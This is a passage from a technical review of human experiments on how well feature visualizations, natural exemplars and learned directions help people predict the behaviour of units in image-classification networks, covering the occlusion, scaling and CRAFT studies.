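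Accuracy varied much more between units than between kinds of reference. The averages of 66 to 68% combine many units for which accuracy was close to chance or just above it with a few that people could predict fairly well. One of these few, in the eighth module, seems to respond to something yellow and black, which is easy to spot in both references and queries. For one unit in the second module, people were clearly below chance, so something in those pictures must have led them to choose the wrong copy.

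Some trials were also harder because the two patches had similar effects. The experimenters measured this with the relative activation difference:

Δ = (a_high − a_low) / a_original

Δ is the difference in activation between the two copies, divided by the activation of the uncovered photograph. It varied widely, even though every query came from the very top of the ranking. Accuracy tended to rise with Δ, more clearly in one branch of the network than in the other. When Δ is close to zero, even someone who knew exactly what the unit responds to might choose wrongly. Part of the shortfall from 100% accuracy is therefore due to the choice of trials and is only weak evidence about the references.

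### The missing advantage of photographs

Before the occlusion experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the laboratory matching task online, with 130 crowd workers for each kind of reference. Accuracy was again higher with natural images (84 ± 3%) than with feature visualizations (65 ± 3%), compared with 92% and 82% in the laboratory. The switch to crowd workers therefore can't explain why natural images have no advantage in the occlusion task.

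Accuracy with synthetic references was about the same in the two online experiments (65% and 67%), but accuracy with natural references fell from 84% to about 67%. This would be expected if much of the natural references' advantage in the matching task came from scenery and objects they shared with the correct query, since both copies in the occlusion task contain nearly the same scenery. The result doesn't prove this, because the experiments used partly different units and a harder task might shrink every difference between references. Still, it weakens the case that photographs better explain what a unit responds to, although they are better for recognizing other photographs of the same sort.

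The size of the patch limits what the experiment can show about synthetic images. These images are supposed to help people make precise distinctions, such as telling an eye unit from a face unit. But a square that covers 16% of the picture will often hide both the eye and much of the face, so a participant who knows that the eye matters would make the same choice as one who believes that the face does. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed size and shape limit how closely a patch can cover the part that drives the unit. The experiment is good evidence that synthetic images don't help people much with coarse interventions, but it doesn't rule out an advantage for finer ones.

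Image generators now make finer interventions possible. *LINE* (2026) describes a method that uses a language model to help label neurons in vision models. In one of its tests, a generative model edits an image to remove only the object named in a neuron's label. Comparing the neuron's activation before and after the edit shows whether the object mattered. The generator sometimes fails to remove the object or adds artifacts, so when the activation is unexpected, either the label or the edit could be at fault. Nobody has yet asked people to predict the effects of these edits.

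Prediction is also harder when a unit responds to the absence of something. *What is Missing?* (2026) studies such neurons. In one example, inserting a colorful patch into an image of a malignant sample produced strong inhibitory signals that the original image did not show. The photographs that most activate such a unit are a poor guide to it, because the feature whose absence matters appears in none of them. Covering part of an image could even raise the unit's activation, if the covered part was suppressing it.

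These interventions all change the image and measure the unit's response, so "causal understanding" in this experiment covers only how the image affects the unit. None of them changes the unit to measure its effect on the model's output, which is what researchers study when they switch off or amplify features in language models.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tested people on a related task, using features from sparse autoencoders trained on a vision model. The 21 initial participants looked at five strongly activating images with the activation marked on each patch, and wrote down what the feature responded to. They then rated the feature's activation in each of 16 patches of ten new images as low, medium or high. This measures whether people know where a feature is active, which would help them guess which patch to cover, but the study didn't cover any patches.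 Participants took 25 minutes on average for two features.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies the counterfactual question to whole language models. Participants see a question, the model's answer and an explanation, and then predict the model's answer to a related question. Participants are instructed to predict what the model will answer, even if they believe a different answer. This guards against a problem similar to the one with prominent objects, where a person can be right without using the explanation.

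### Newer visualizations on the same task

Better synthetic images might help people more on the occlusion task. The MACO study that *Sparks of Explainability* describes tested this. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) first published it in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. They argue that the method of Olah and colleagues breaks down on newer, deeper networks, where its images contain far more fine-grained noise than photographs do.

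MACO treats an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. People rely mainly on phase to recognize objects. MACO therefore fixes all the magnitudes at their average over a large set of photographs and optimizes only the phases:

φ* = argmax over φ of E[ a(T(F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)))) ]

Here φ stands for the phases and r for the fixed magnitudes, F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image, T is a random crop with added noise, and a is the unit's activation. Because the magnitudes can't change, the optimization can't build up fine-grained noise. The method also produces a transparency mask, which fades out regions that had little influence during the optimization.

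Fel and colleagues recruited 191 people online and assigned each to one of four conditions: the older visualizations, MACO with the mask, MACO without it, or no references. They excluded 17 people who scored significantly below chance, which left 174. Everyone judged 19 units in each of three networks: VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The references were four visualizations in a grid. All the units were in the output layer, where each stands for a class such as peacock, broccoli or obelisk.

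The experimenters also moved one of the patches. In a pilot with 42 people, they had followed the original rule and put it where the activation stayed highest. This was often on the background, and people without any references were right 83% of the time. In the main experiment, they put it on another object in the picture or on a different part of the same object. The other patch stayed where it lowered the activation most.

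The results are differences in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance of a correct answer. Compared with no references, MACO raised the log-odds by 0.69 with the mask and 0.92 without it. Compared with the older visualizations, it raised them by 0.43 with the mask and 0.66 without it. Someone who would be right 60% of the time without references would be right about 75% of the time with the masked MACO images, 79% with the unmasked ones and 66% with the older visualizations. The difference between the two versions of MACO was not significant.

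The older visualizations did not differ significantly from no references, and Fel and colleagues conclude that they fail to help people understand deeper networks. Yet the figures above imply that the older visualizations raised the log-odds by about 0.26, close to the 0.30 increase (from 60% to 67%) that Zimmermann and colleagues found. The two experiments used different networks, units and patches, so the close agreement may be partly luck. But both results are consistent with a small benefit, even though only the one from Zimmermann and colleagues was significant.

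MACO's larger benefit shows that synthetic images can improve people's predictions of an intervention's effect by more than a few points. It is less clear how far this extends to units inside a network. A participant who recognizes a peacock in the visualization only has to choose the copy in which the peacock is less covered, but hidden units often respond to things with no ordinary name. The result also doesn't show that MACO images are better than photographs, since photographs of peacocks would presumably have made the task easy too. Fel and colleagues caution that realistic images need not explain a network well.

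People found the ViT harder to predict than ResNet50 (by 0.49 in log-odds) or VGG16 (by 0.35). It remains unclear whether MACO helps more on some networks than on others, because a statistical model that allowed for this fitted the data about as well as one that did not. The researchers chose the simpler model.

Görgün and colleagues later used the occlusion task to test VITAL, in a study separate from their ratings experiment. The 42 participants judged four output units and nine units inside ResNet50. For the inner units, they were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the older visualizations. For the output units, the figures were 100%, 93% and 90%. Each method had 126 answers for the inner units and 42 for the output units, so VITAL led MACO by eight answers on the inner units and three on the output units. Differences of that size could be due to chance.

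All the methods scored far above the 67% that Zimmermann and colleagues had found with synthetic images, including the older type of visualization they had tested. Something other than image quality must therefore have made this version of the task easier, perhaps the choice of units or the placement of the patches. Görgün and colleagues had no group without references, and such a group had already reached 83% in the pilot by Fel and colleagues.

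## Nine models, and query images that activate less strongly

The matching experiments so far used one network, InceptionV1, and took every query image from the extreme ends of a unit's activation range. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the matching task on nine networks of different sizes and designs, then repeated it on two of them with queries that activate the unit less strongly. People did no better on the larger networks, and their accuracy fell sharply when the queries were less extreme.

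### Why scale might have helped

Zimmermann and colleagues had two reasons to expect that larger networks and datasets would make units easier to understand. Networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on features that people also use. And a small network may have to represent several features in each unit, whereas a larger one can represent more of them in separate units.

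The nine networks allow several comparisons. GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest of them, is another name for InceptionV1.

| What varies | Networks |
|---|---|
| Size | From GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million) |
| Depth and width | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 |
| Type of computation | ViT-B (a vision transformer), ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) |
| Training data | ResNet-50 and ViT-B, trained on about 1 million ImageNet photographs, against CLIP versions of both, trained on 400 million images |
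| Robustness | ResNet-50 against a version trained to resist small, deliberate alterations of its input |

Some of these comparisons isolate the effect of size or data better than others. CLIP networks learn to match images with captions, so the CLIP versions differ from the originals in their training task as well as in the amount of data. Networks that differ in size usually differ in design too. The study could therefore reveal a large and consistent benefit of scale, but a small one would be hard to attribute to size or data alone.

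### Units, participants and checks

The experimenters sampled 84 units from each network, each time picking a random layer and then a random unit from that layer. Drawing from all the units at once would have favored later layers, which usually have more units in convolutional networks. In GoogLeNet they used only the last layers of each module, as in the earlier studies. In the other convolutional networks they also sampled normalization layers, which rescale activations.

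In a pilot, the first authors and other lab members judged GoogLeNet and the robust ResNet-50, and their accuracy on the two networks differed by 10 percentage points. The experimenters decided that a difference of at least this size would matter in practice and chose the number of units to detect it. The study could therefore easily miss a difference of a few points.

Trials had the same layout as in the earlier matching experiments, with 18 reference images and two query photographs. For each network and each kind of reference, 63 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk did 40 main trials each, which gives 30 answers per unit. At 80% accuracy, the standard error for 30 answers is about 7 percentage points, so the score of any one unit is rough, though the averages are fairly precise.

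The experimenters collected 133,310 responses from more than 1,900 people and kept the 76,000 that passed every check. They rejected participants who missed more than one of five catch trials, rushed the instructions, took too little or too much time overall, or picked the same position on the screen in over 90% of trials. About 10,600 responses were rejected only because the worker had taken part before. Another 35% of all responses failed for other reasons, so the scores describe fairly careful workers.

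### About 80% on every network

With natural exemplars, people were right about 80% of the time on all nine networks, and most of the differences between networks were not significant. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) quotes 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the vision transformer, but argues that people reached these scores partly by ruling out the wrong query. People did somewhat worse on the newer designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on GoogLeNet. The study's project page says that GoogLeNet is more interpretable than the eight other networks, which is a stronger claim than the significance tests support.

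The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85% and had no visible relation to how well people predicted from photographs what activates the networks' units. A measure of how closely a network's decisions resemble people's had no visible relation to it either. This is evidence against the idea that a network with more human-like decisions must have more understandable units.

In most networks, a layer's position had little relation to how well people predicted its units. In the two CLIP networks, however, people did better on later layers, with a rank correlation of 0.39 for the ResNet and 0.64 for the transformer. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on a very large dataset may make later layers easier to interpret at the expense of earlier ones. If so, more data does affect interpretability, but the gains and losses cancel out in an average over all layers.

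The experimenters' choice of layers may also partly explain GoogLeNet's good results. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because GoogLeNet also ranks first among 835 networks on an automated score that Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel later fitted to these human responses in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*.

The range of sizes is modest. The largest network, ConvNeXt-B, has 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. The largest vision model of the time had 22 billion parameters, about 250 times as many as ConvNeXt-B, but its weights were not public. Given the trend, Zimmermann and colleagues think it unlikely that larger models would change the results much. They may well be right, but they showed only that scale did not help within the range they tested.

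### Synthetic images on seven networks

The experimenters left the two vision transformers out of the synthetic condition. The usual method gave incoherent images for them, and the one published adaptation seemed to work only because it added so much noise that it amounted to a random search. On the other seven networks, people did worse with synthetic images than with photographs. The advantage of photographs that Borowski and colleagues found therefore extends beyond InceptionV1.

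Borowski and colleagues had suspected that synthetic images did poorly partly because of untuned settings and the diversity term. The new study tuned the settings more carefully, because values chosen for GoogLeNet worked badly on other models. In extreme cases, even two units in the same layer needed different settings. For each unit, a program ran at least 2,500 steps of gradient ascent and stopped when the gradient no longer shrank. It then searched for the largest diversity weight at which the images still activated the unit at least as strongly as every photograph did.

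This removes an unfair advantage for GoogLeNet, but it only partly addresses the suspicion. The program tuned the images for activation and variety, and neither guarantees that a person can interpret them. Setting the diversity weight as high as possible might make them harder to interpret.

The robust ResNet-50 resists small changes to its input, so gradient ascent on it should produce synthetic images with less of the unreadable noise that regularization has to suppress. These images helped people significantly more than those from the ordinary ResNet-50, and more than those from any other network except GoogLeNet. Even on this network, photographs helped far more. Noise is therefore part of the problem with synthetic images, but removing some of it does not make them as helpful as photographs.

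Across the seven networks, accuracy with synthetic images tended to fall as the network's ImageNet accuracy rose. Confident answers were more often correct than less confident ones for almost all the networks when people saw photographs, but for two networks at most when they saw synthetic images.

When people predicted a unit well from photographs, they did not reliably predict it well from synthetic images. The rank correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.46, depending on the network. Each score is based on only 30 answers, so noise must be part of the reason the correlations are low. Still, interpretability evidently depends on the display as well as the unit, and a unit that is unclear in one display may be fairly clear in another.

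### Moving the queries away from the extreme

The 80% accuracy comes from the easiest version of the task. For each unit, the 180 photographs that activated it most strongly served as references and the next 20 as queries. These photographs came from ImageNet's training set of about 1.28 million images, so the stronger query was always in the top 0.016%.

Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task harder for ResNet-50 and its CLIP version. The reference images still came from the extremes of the unit's activations, but the stronger query image now came from the 99th percentile ("medium"), the 95th ("hard") or the 85th ("very hard"). The weaker query image evidently came from the 1st, 5th or 15th percentile, since the experimenters chose it in the standard task by the same procedure from the other end, and their plot of activation distributions marks the 5th and 15th percentiles as well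 as the 95th and 85th.

Accuracy with natural exemplars dropped steeply between easy and medium, and continued to fall as the queries became less extreme. The paper plots these accuracies but does not give the numbers. Accuracy declined for almost every unit, and even units with high scores on the easy task could drop a lot. By mistake, only 63 of the 80 units in this experiment were the same at every level, but those 63 alone showed the same pattern.

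Zimmermann and colleagues are less clear about synthetic images. They write that they did not test these in the hard condition because scores were already low, but their plot includes a hard condition for ResNet-50, with accuracy close to chance.

### What the 99th percentile means in images

Medium queries rank far below easy ones, although the experimenters describe the medium task as only slightly more difficult and the percentile drops only from just above 99.98 to 99. About 190 photographs activate the unit more strongly than a typical easy query, compared with about 12,800 for a medium query, 64,000 for a hard one and 192,000 for a very hard one.

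The medium query, at the 99th percentile, can differ from the reference images much more for some units than for others. ImageNet has 1,000 categories with roughly 1,280 training photographs each, so the 12,800 photographs above that percentile would fill ten categories. If a unit responds to one breed of dog, its reference images all show that breed, but there are far too few photographs of the breed to reach down to the 99th percentile. The medium query then shows something else, perhaps another animal with similar fur, and looking for the breed will not help the participant find it. If a unit responds to something common, such as curved edges, the medium query may still contain the same thing as the references.

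However, even the very hard task compares an image from near the top 15% of activations with one from near the bottom 15%, and leaves out the 70% in between. Predicting how a unit responds to ordinary photographs is therefore harder than any task the participants were given.

### Do people learn only the peak?

Zimmermann and colleagues infer that people's understanding of a unit's overall behavior is relatively limited. If so, people learn from the reference images what activates the unit most strongly, but little about its other responses. This is consistent with the theorem by Geirhos and colleagues that a function's extremes need not constrain its other values.

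The harder task might be unfair, however, if a unit's activations form separate clusters, such as a small cluster of very strong responses to one kind of thing and a larger one of moderate responses to another. References from one cluster would then not help people judge queries from the other. To check this, the experimenters plotted the activations of 15 random units and found a single smooth peak that tapered off on both sides. They conclude that the harder queries probably belong to the same regime as the easy ones.

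The check is weaker than it looks. The 15 units came from GoogLeNet, but the difficulty experiment used two ResNets. A unit's positive references make up only 0.014% of the images, so a separate cluster of that size wouldn't show up in a plot of the whole distribution. A smooth curve also doesn't show that a unit responds to only one kind of thing, because its responses to cats and to cars can overlap in strength and form a single peak.

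But even if the objection were correct, it would do little to defend the displays. It would mean that the top images belong to a special regime and that people who study them learn only about that regime. That would be a reason not to blame the participants, but it would also support the conclusion that top examples are a poor guide to the unit's behavior as a whole.

### The effect of a smaller activation gap

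A more serious difficulty is that the harder queries are both less like the references and closer to each other in activation. In the occlusion experiment, too, Zimmermann and colleagues found that people did better when the two copies differed more in activation. Perhaps any observer with imperfect knowledge would lose accuracy as that difference shrinks, even one who understood the middle of the activation range as well as the top.

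In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) tested a program that picks whichever query is most similar in color, visual structure or category to one of the nine top images. Its accuracy also fell when the queries were less extreme, so the decline isn't limited to people. This result doesn't separate the two explanations, though, because the program, like people, has no information about the unit except its top images.

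A better comparison is an imaginary observer whose knowledge is equally good everywhere. Suppose this observer senses the activation of each query with some random error, and the error is the same size across the whole range. Its d′ is then proportional to the gap between the two queries. If the unit's activations follow a normal distribution, the gap follows from the percentiles, and the observer's accuracy on a harder task is

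accuracy = Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.83) · g / g_easy )

Here g is the gap on the harder task and g_easy is the gap on the easy one, both in standard deviations. The 0.83 is ResNet-50's accuracy on the easy task, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Task | Images above the stronger query | Gap in standard deviations | Accuracy of the imaginary observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 190 | 7.2 | 83% (the starting point) |
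| Medium | 12,800 | 4.7 | 73% |
| Hard | 64,000 | 3.3 | 67% |
| Very hard | 192,000 | 2.1 | 61% |

This observer loses 10 points between the easy and medium tasks despite judging activations in the middle of the range as well as extreme ones. Real activations often have longer tails than a normal distribution, which would make the expected drop larger. For synthetic images, an observer who starts at 65%, the score in the earlier online experiment with InceptionV1, would fall to 57% on the hard task, which is close to chance.

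So to show that people learn only the peak, the decline would have to be steeper than the smaller gap alone would produce. Zimmermann and colleagues did not make this comparison. Their results are equally compatible with people having a vague idea of how the unit behaves throughout its range, which is enough to judge large differences but not small ones.

Under either explanation, top examples are about equally poor guides to a unit's ordinary responses, but the two explanations suggest different remedies. If people know only what activates the unit most strongly, showing them examples from the middle of the range should improve their predictions a good deal. If their knowledge is vague across the whole range, they need a clearer account of what the unit responds to. The experiment used only extreme examples as references, so it can't show which remedy would work.

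The experiment also can't show which end of the range makes the task harder, because both queries became less extreme at the same time. On the easy task, a participant can succeed by noticing that one query resembles the minimal references, and this clue gets weaker as the weaker query becomes less extreme. Changing one query at a time would separate the two effects.

### The dataset and the price of testing a whole network

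Zimmermann and colleagues released their results as the ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI) dataset. It covers 767 units and contains the query and reference images and each response, with the participant's confidence and reaction time. Responses that failed the checks are in a separate file. Counts differ slightly between versions. The first public release, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), had just over 120,000 responses, of which more than 69,000 passed the checks.

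Zimmermann and colleagues released the data because collecting it is expensive. They paid crowd workers about $12,000 for the whole study, which produced scores for only about 84 units per network. Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units, at 30 answers each, would take more than 200,000 responses and cost around $25,000, for one small network and one kind of display. They hoped that other researchers would use the data to build a program that predicts people's scores. Such a program could replace most of the participants or even help to train networks whose units are easier to understand.

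They made a first attempt to predict the scores from simple properties of a unit's activations. They tested whether people find a unit easier to predict if its response is concentrated in one part of the image, or if it responds to few images and therefore presumably to something specific. Neither property predicted the scores reliably, although the second had a modest correlation with them (up to 0.40) in the CLIP ResNet.

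Individual units differed far more than whole networks did, and these properties did not explain why. One possible explanation is that the units that are hard to predict respond to several unrelated things. The study could not test this because it assumed that each feature has its own unit. Zimmermann and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that people score above chance on single units, but they accept that a network may also spread its features across many units.

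## Single neurons compared with learned directions

Some errors in these experiments may come from the units themselves, whatever the display, because some units are polysemantic. An experimenter can measure this effect by keeping the display and replacing the unit with one that should respond to a single thing. In *Local vs Distributed Representations* (2024), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues ran the matching task on 80 neurons of ResNet-50, counting each whole channel as a neuron, and on 80 directions that each combine many neurons. People did better on the directions, most clearly in the deepest layers. The study appeared in a journal in 2026 as *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*.

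### Factoring a layer's activations

The directions come from CRAFT, a method that Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) developed to find the visual concepts a classifier uses. It has four steps:

1. Collect a set of images. CRAFT normally takes those that the model assigns to one class, but Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that most activate a given neuron.
2. Cut crops from the images and enlarge each to full size, so that each input shows only one region.
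3. Run the crops through the network up to the chosen layer and average each channel over positions. This gives a matrix A with one row per crop and one column per channel. Its entries are never negative, because the network has set negative values to zero.
4. Find two smaller matrices, also without negative entries, whose product is as close as possible to A.

In symbols, the last step is

A ≈ UWᵀ, where U and W minimize ½‖A − UWᵀ‖² subject to U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

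The double bars stand for the sum of squared errors over all entries. Each column of W is a direction, a fixed pattern of activity across the channels. Each row of U lists the amount of each direction in one crop.

Suppose a layer has three channels. Cats activate the first two equally, and cars activate the last two equally. Each row of A is then a multiple of (1, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1). The middle channel responds to both cats and cars, but the factorization recovers a separate direction for each.

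Because none of the values are negative, the method builds each crop's activations by adding directions together and can't cancel part of one with another. Fel and colleagues write that non-negativity also encourages sparse solutions, in which each crop uses few directions and each direction uses few channels. But the solution is generally not unique, and the algorithm is only guaranteed to reach a local optimum, so a second run could return different directions.

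To score a new image, the program keeps W fixed and fits the non-negative coefficients that best reproduce the image's activations. Researchers can then rank images by their coefficient for one direction, just as they can rank them by a neuron's activation.

Colin and colleagues split the activations for each neuron's 300 images into ten directions. They kept the direction that most often had the largest coefficient in an image. This is a much smaller task than training a sparse autoencoder, because the ten directions only have to account for a few hundred images that already have something in common.

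### Three versions of the matching task

The 80 neurons came from 43 layers across ResNet-50's four blocks. They were nearly the same neurons that Zimmermann and colleagues had used, and accuracy was similar to that in the earlier study. Each trial had the usual 18 references and two queries, and each participant judged either 40 neurons or 40 directions. The researchers analyzed 15,720 answers from the 393 of 560 participants who passed the practice and attention checks.

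The first experiment used this basic task, which allows a shortcut. If a neuron responds to fish scales, its top photographs show fish and its bottom ones may show dogs, so a participant can pick the fish without noticing scales. For the second, the experimenters therefore matched the weakly activating images to the strongly activating ones by semantic class, using WordNet, a database that arranges concepts from specific to general. For some trials they found only a loose match. The third experiment kept the matching and replaced four of the nine photographs on each side with MACO visualizations.

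In all three experiments, people were significantly more accurate with directions than with neurons. The statistical model accounted for differences between units and between people, so a few unusual neurons are unlikely to explain the result. The advantage also grew with depth in every experiment, and the table shows how large it was in the last block.

| Experiment | Participants analyzed | Advantage of directions in the last block |
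|---|---|---|
| I: photographs | 138 | 8.2 points |
| II: photographs, matched by class | 133 | 17.1 points |
| III: photographs and MACO images, matched by class | 122 | 18.9 points |

In the last block, the advantage of directions over neurons more than doubled because people did worse on neurons. Their accuracy on neurons fell from 80.2% in the first experiment to 68.3% in the third, while their accuracy on directions barely changed, from 88.4% to 87.2%. Most of the increase appeared in the second experiment, which suggests that in the first, people got some of the deep neurons right by recognizing the class of object. This would make sense, since units near the output tend to be specific to classes.

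The statistical support for this reading is weak. Colin and colleagues found no significant change in the advantage between the first two experiments across the whole network. A second analysis, which accounted for how close the match was on each trial, also supported the simpler model in which matching does not affect the advantage. But both tests pool the four blocks, so they could easily miss an effect confined to the last one. The researchers also inspected the trials and judged that the matching had only partly worked.

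People did significantly worse in the third experiment, which replaced four photographs with synthetic visualizations, than in the second, mainly on deeper layers. The synthetic images may have confused them, or they may have needed the four missing photographs. Testing people with only five photographs would distinguish between these explanations.

### How many errors the neurons account for

In the last block, people were wrong on 19.8% of the basic trials with neurons and 11.6% with directions, so using directions removed about two fifths of the errors. The rest remained even though each direction should represent one thing and the queries were about as easy as such queries get. Using directions made less difference in the earlier blocks.

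Polysemantic neurons may not explain the whole improvement, because a neuron would have to respond to quite a lot of different things before this task became much harder. The references are nine random images from the neuron's top 150, and the correct query apparently comes from the same range. If those 150 images show k equally common kinds of thing, the chance that no reference shows the same kind as the query is (1 − 1/k)⁹, which is 3% for three kinds, 13% for five and 39% for ten. A participant who guesses on those trials and gets all the others right would lose about 1, 7 and 19 percentage points, respectively.

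On these assumptions, neurons would need an average of five or six unrelated meanings to produce an eight-point gap. That is possible, but some neurons may instead have one meaning that people overlook, such as a texture that appears on very different objects. Mixed references may also confuse people, even when one of them matches the query. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

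### Is the comparison fair?

Taking the direction from the neuron's own images makes the comparison fairer. Both units belong to the same layer and respond to overlapping sets of photographs, so neither comes from an easier part of the network. The neurons were also a broad sample, not chosen for being interpretable.

The directions, on the other hand, had been selected. Each was the most prominent of ten, and participants never saw the other nine. This selection matters, because Colin and colleagues got a weaker result with a second rule, which kept the direction that ranked first most often across a wider pool of 2,900 images. People scored 81% on those directions, not significantly better than on neurons (p = .16). The estimate still favored the directions, with odds of a correct answer about 40% higher, so the two rules don't contradict each other. But the researchers chose the first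 rule after further analysis of both, and used only that one in the later experiments. Those experiments therefore confirm that people do better with these particular directions, but aren't independent evidence that people do better with learned directions in general.

Another problem is that the experimenters chose the pool of images using the neuron's activations. They took the 2,500 validation images that activated the neuron most and the 400 that activated it least, then ranked the same 2,900 images again to illustrate the direction. If a direction also responds to something unrelated in the remaining 94% of the validation set, participants could not have seen it. A direction could therefore look as if it had one meaning because of how the pool was chosen. The selection may also have put some directions at a disadvantage by leaving out their best examples, and it is hard to say which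 effect is larger.

It is also unclear how much a direction explains about the neuron it came from. The factorization finds patterns in the whole layer, and the chosen pattern need not involve that neuron strongly. For a neuron that responds to fur, the most prominent direction in its top images might be one for dogs. People could score very well on the dog direction and still know little about the neuron.

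A useful control would keep the same neuron and change only the examples shown. The experimenters could sort the neuron's top photographs into visually similar groups, then take the references and the correct query from the largest group. If people scored as well with these photographs as with the learned direction, the benefit would come from showing a more uniform set of photographs, and researchers could get it without learning any directions.

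### How much the output depends on each unit

People might find a direction clear even if the network hardly uses it. Colin and colleagues checked this by switching units off. For an image that strongly activates a unit, they set the activity along that unit to zero, ran the rest of the network, and measured the drop in the logit, the score that the network gives a class before it turns scores into probabilities:

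Δy = y − y′

Here y is the original logit and y′ is the logit without the unit. Averaged over the 300 images that activated each unit most, the drop was significantly larger for directions than for neurons, with one exception. The difference grew with depth, as did the human advantage.

Much of this difference probably comes from how the directions are built. Ten directions must reproduce a whole layer's activity on the neuron's images, so the most prominent one carries a large share of that activity. A neuron is one of at least 64 channels, and one of as many as 2,048 in the last block. Removing a direction therefore removes far more activity than removing a neuron, and the gap grows as layers get wider. The test shows that the directions matter to the output, but showing that they matter more than neurons do would require removing equal amounts of activity in both cases, or comparing the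 learned directions with random ones of the same size.

### Coherent examples and understanding

Colin and colleagues call their measure visual coherence and describe it as a loose proxy for interpretability, since people can group images correctly without being able to explain why the images belong together.

Coherence may even make it harder to identify what a direction responds to. If its top photographs all show the same kind of fish in the same blue water, matching is easy, but scales, fins and water all remain possible explanations. A more varied set would lower the matching score but rule out more explanations.

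The human tests in *CRAFT* show that coherence and usefulness can differ widely. In one, people saw five crops from images of a single class, so they could not use the object's category, and had to find the crop that belonged to a different direction. Guessing would give 20%, but 36 experts were right 70% of the time and 37 lay people 61%, so people could clearly see what the crops had in common. When Fel and colleagues split a direction further by factoring an earlier layer, the figures rose to 75% and 67%, though only the lay people's improvement was significant.

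In a separate test, people studied a model's predictions, with or without explanations, then predicted its output on new images. The table shows the average results over three sessions for people who saw CRAFT's explanations and people who saw none.

| What the model had to tell apart | No explanation | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62% | 94% |
| Kinds of leaf | 75% | 86% |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 60% | 52% |

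The explanations were very effective at exposing the husky model's bias. On the foxes, where the aim was to understand complicated failures, none of the methods tested improved on the score without explanations. So the same kind of coherent direction can help a lot or not at all, depending on what someone needs to predict. None of these tests included neurons, so they don't show whether neurons would have done worse.

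Work on sparse autoencoders for vision has reached similar conclusions. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that an explanation should make sense to people, be testable by controlled experiment, and allow precise intervention. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that coherent top examples alone may not establish that a feature influences what the model does.

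### Other comparisons in vision models

In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2025), Dey, Taylor and colleagues compared the neurons of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with its principal components, the perpendicular directions along which a layer's activations vary most. People in their user study found the components significantly more interpretable. Principal components can have negative entries and need not be sparse, so the benefit of using directions instead of single neurons doesn't seem to depend on CRAFT's constraints.

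Neurons matched labeled visual concepts better than random directions did in one automated test, although Colin and colleagues suggest that interpreting neurons might be no more meaningful than interpreting arbitrary directions. *Network Dissection* (2017) studied the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. It rotated the layer's axes at random, which replaces every neuron with a mixture of neurons but loses no information, and then measured how well each unit matched a concept. The larger the rotation, the fewer interpretable units remained. Well-chosen directions can still be more interpretable than neurons.

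The choice of unit could also have affected Zimmermann and colleagues' comparison of nine networks, which found little difference between them. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues argue that testing neurons can hide differences between models, because some models represent more features per neuron than others. Their study tests people on sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers, but it assumes that each feature has a single meaning and doesn't include neurons for comparison.

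Automated scores don't fill this gap. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes one that averages the similarity between pairs of images, giving more weight to images that activate the unit strongly. According to *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, this is one of the few scores for vision features that anyone has checked with people. But the score still measures how similar the activating images are, and the matching task rewards the same kind of coherence. The same paper found that established scores for autoencoder features don't correlate with one another, so the ranking of features depends heavily on the score used.

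It also says there is only inconclusive evidence that autoencoder features are more interpretable than neurons. The favorable studies it cites concern language and protein models, and other studies have found the features unstable. A direct test in vision would test people on neurons and autoencoder features from the same layer, with examples of both drawn from the whole dataset. No one seems to have run such a test, so the case for autoencoder features over neurons in vision rests largely on results with other kinds of learned directions.

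## Correct answers by elimination, and a test without a wrong option

A participant in the matching task can find the right query by rejecting the wrong one. If all nine minimal references show corn and one query does too, the other query must be correct, whatever the unit responds to. Colin and colleagues had tried to limit this shortcut by matching the minimal images to the maximal ones by class. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, they measured how well people do using the shortcut alone.

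They repeated the task on two of the nine networks from the earlier comparison, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, but replaced the maximal references with images of middling activation, at rank 25,000 of 50,000. These images show little or nothing about what activates the unit, so people who relied on the maximal references should have scored 50%. Instead, participants scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 (62 participants, 2,480 answers) and 53.6% on ViT-B/32 (46 participants, 1,840 answers).

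The 95% confidence intervals are 58.1–62.0% for ResNet-50 and 51.3–55.9% for the ViT, so both scores are significantly above chance. However, these intervals treat all answers as independent, and each participant gave 40 answers, many of them about the same units as other answers. Wider intervals would hardly affect the conclusion for ResNet-50, but the ViT's score might no longer differ clearly from 50%.

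The extra correct answers probably came from the minimal images. The queries alone probably don't explain them, since Borowski and colleagues found that people without any references scored close to chance. The middling images may have helped a little by showing how other pictures differ from the minimal ones.

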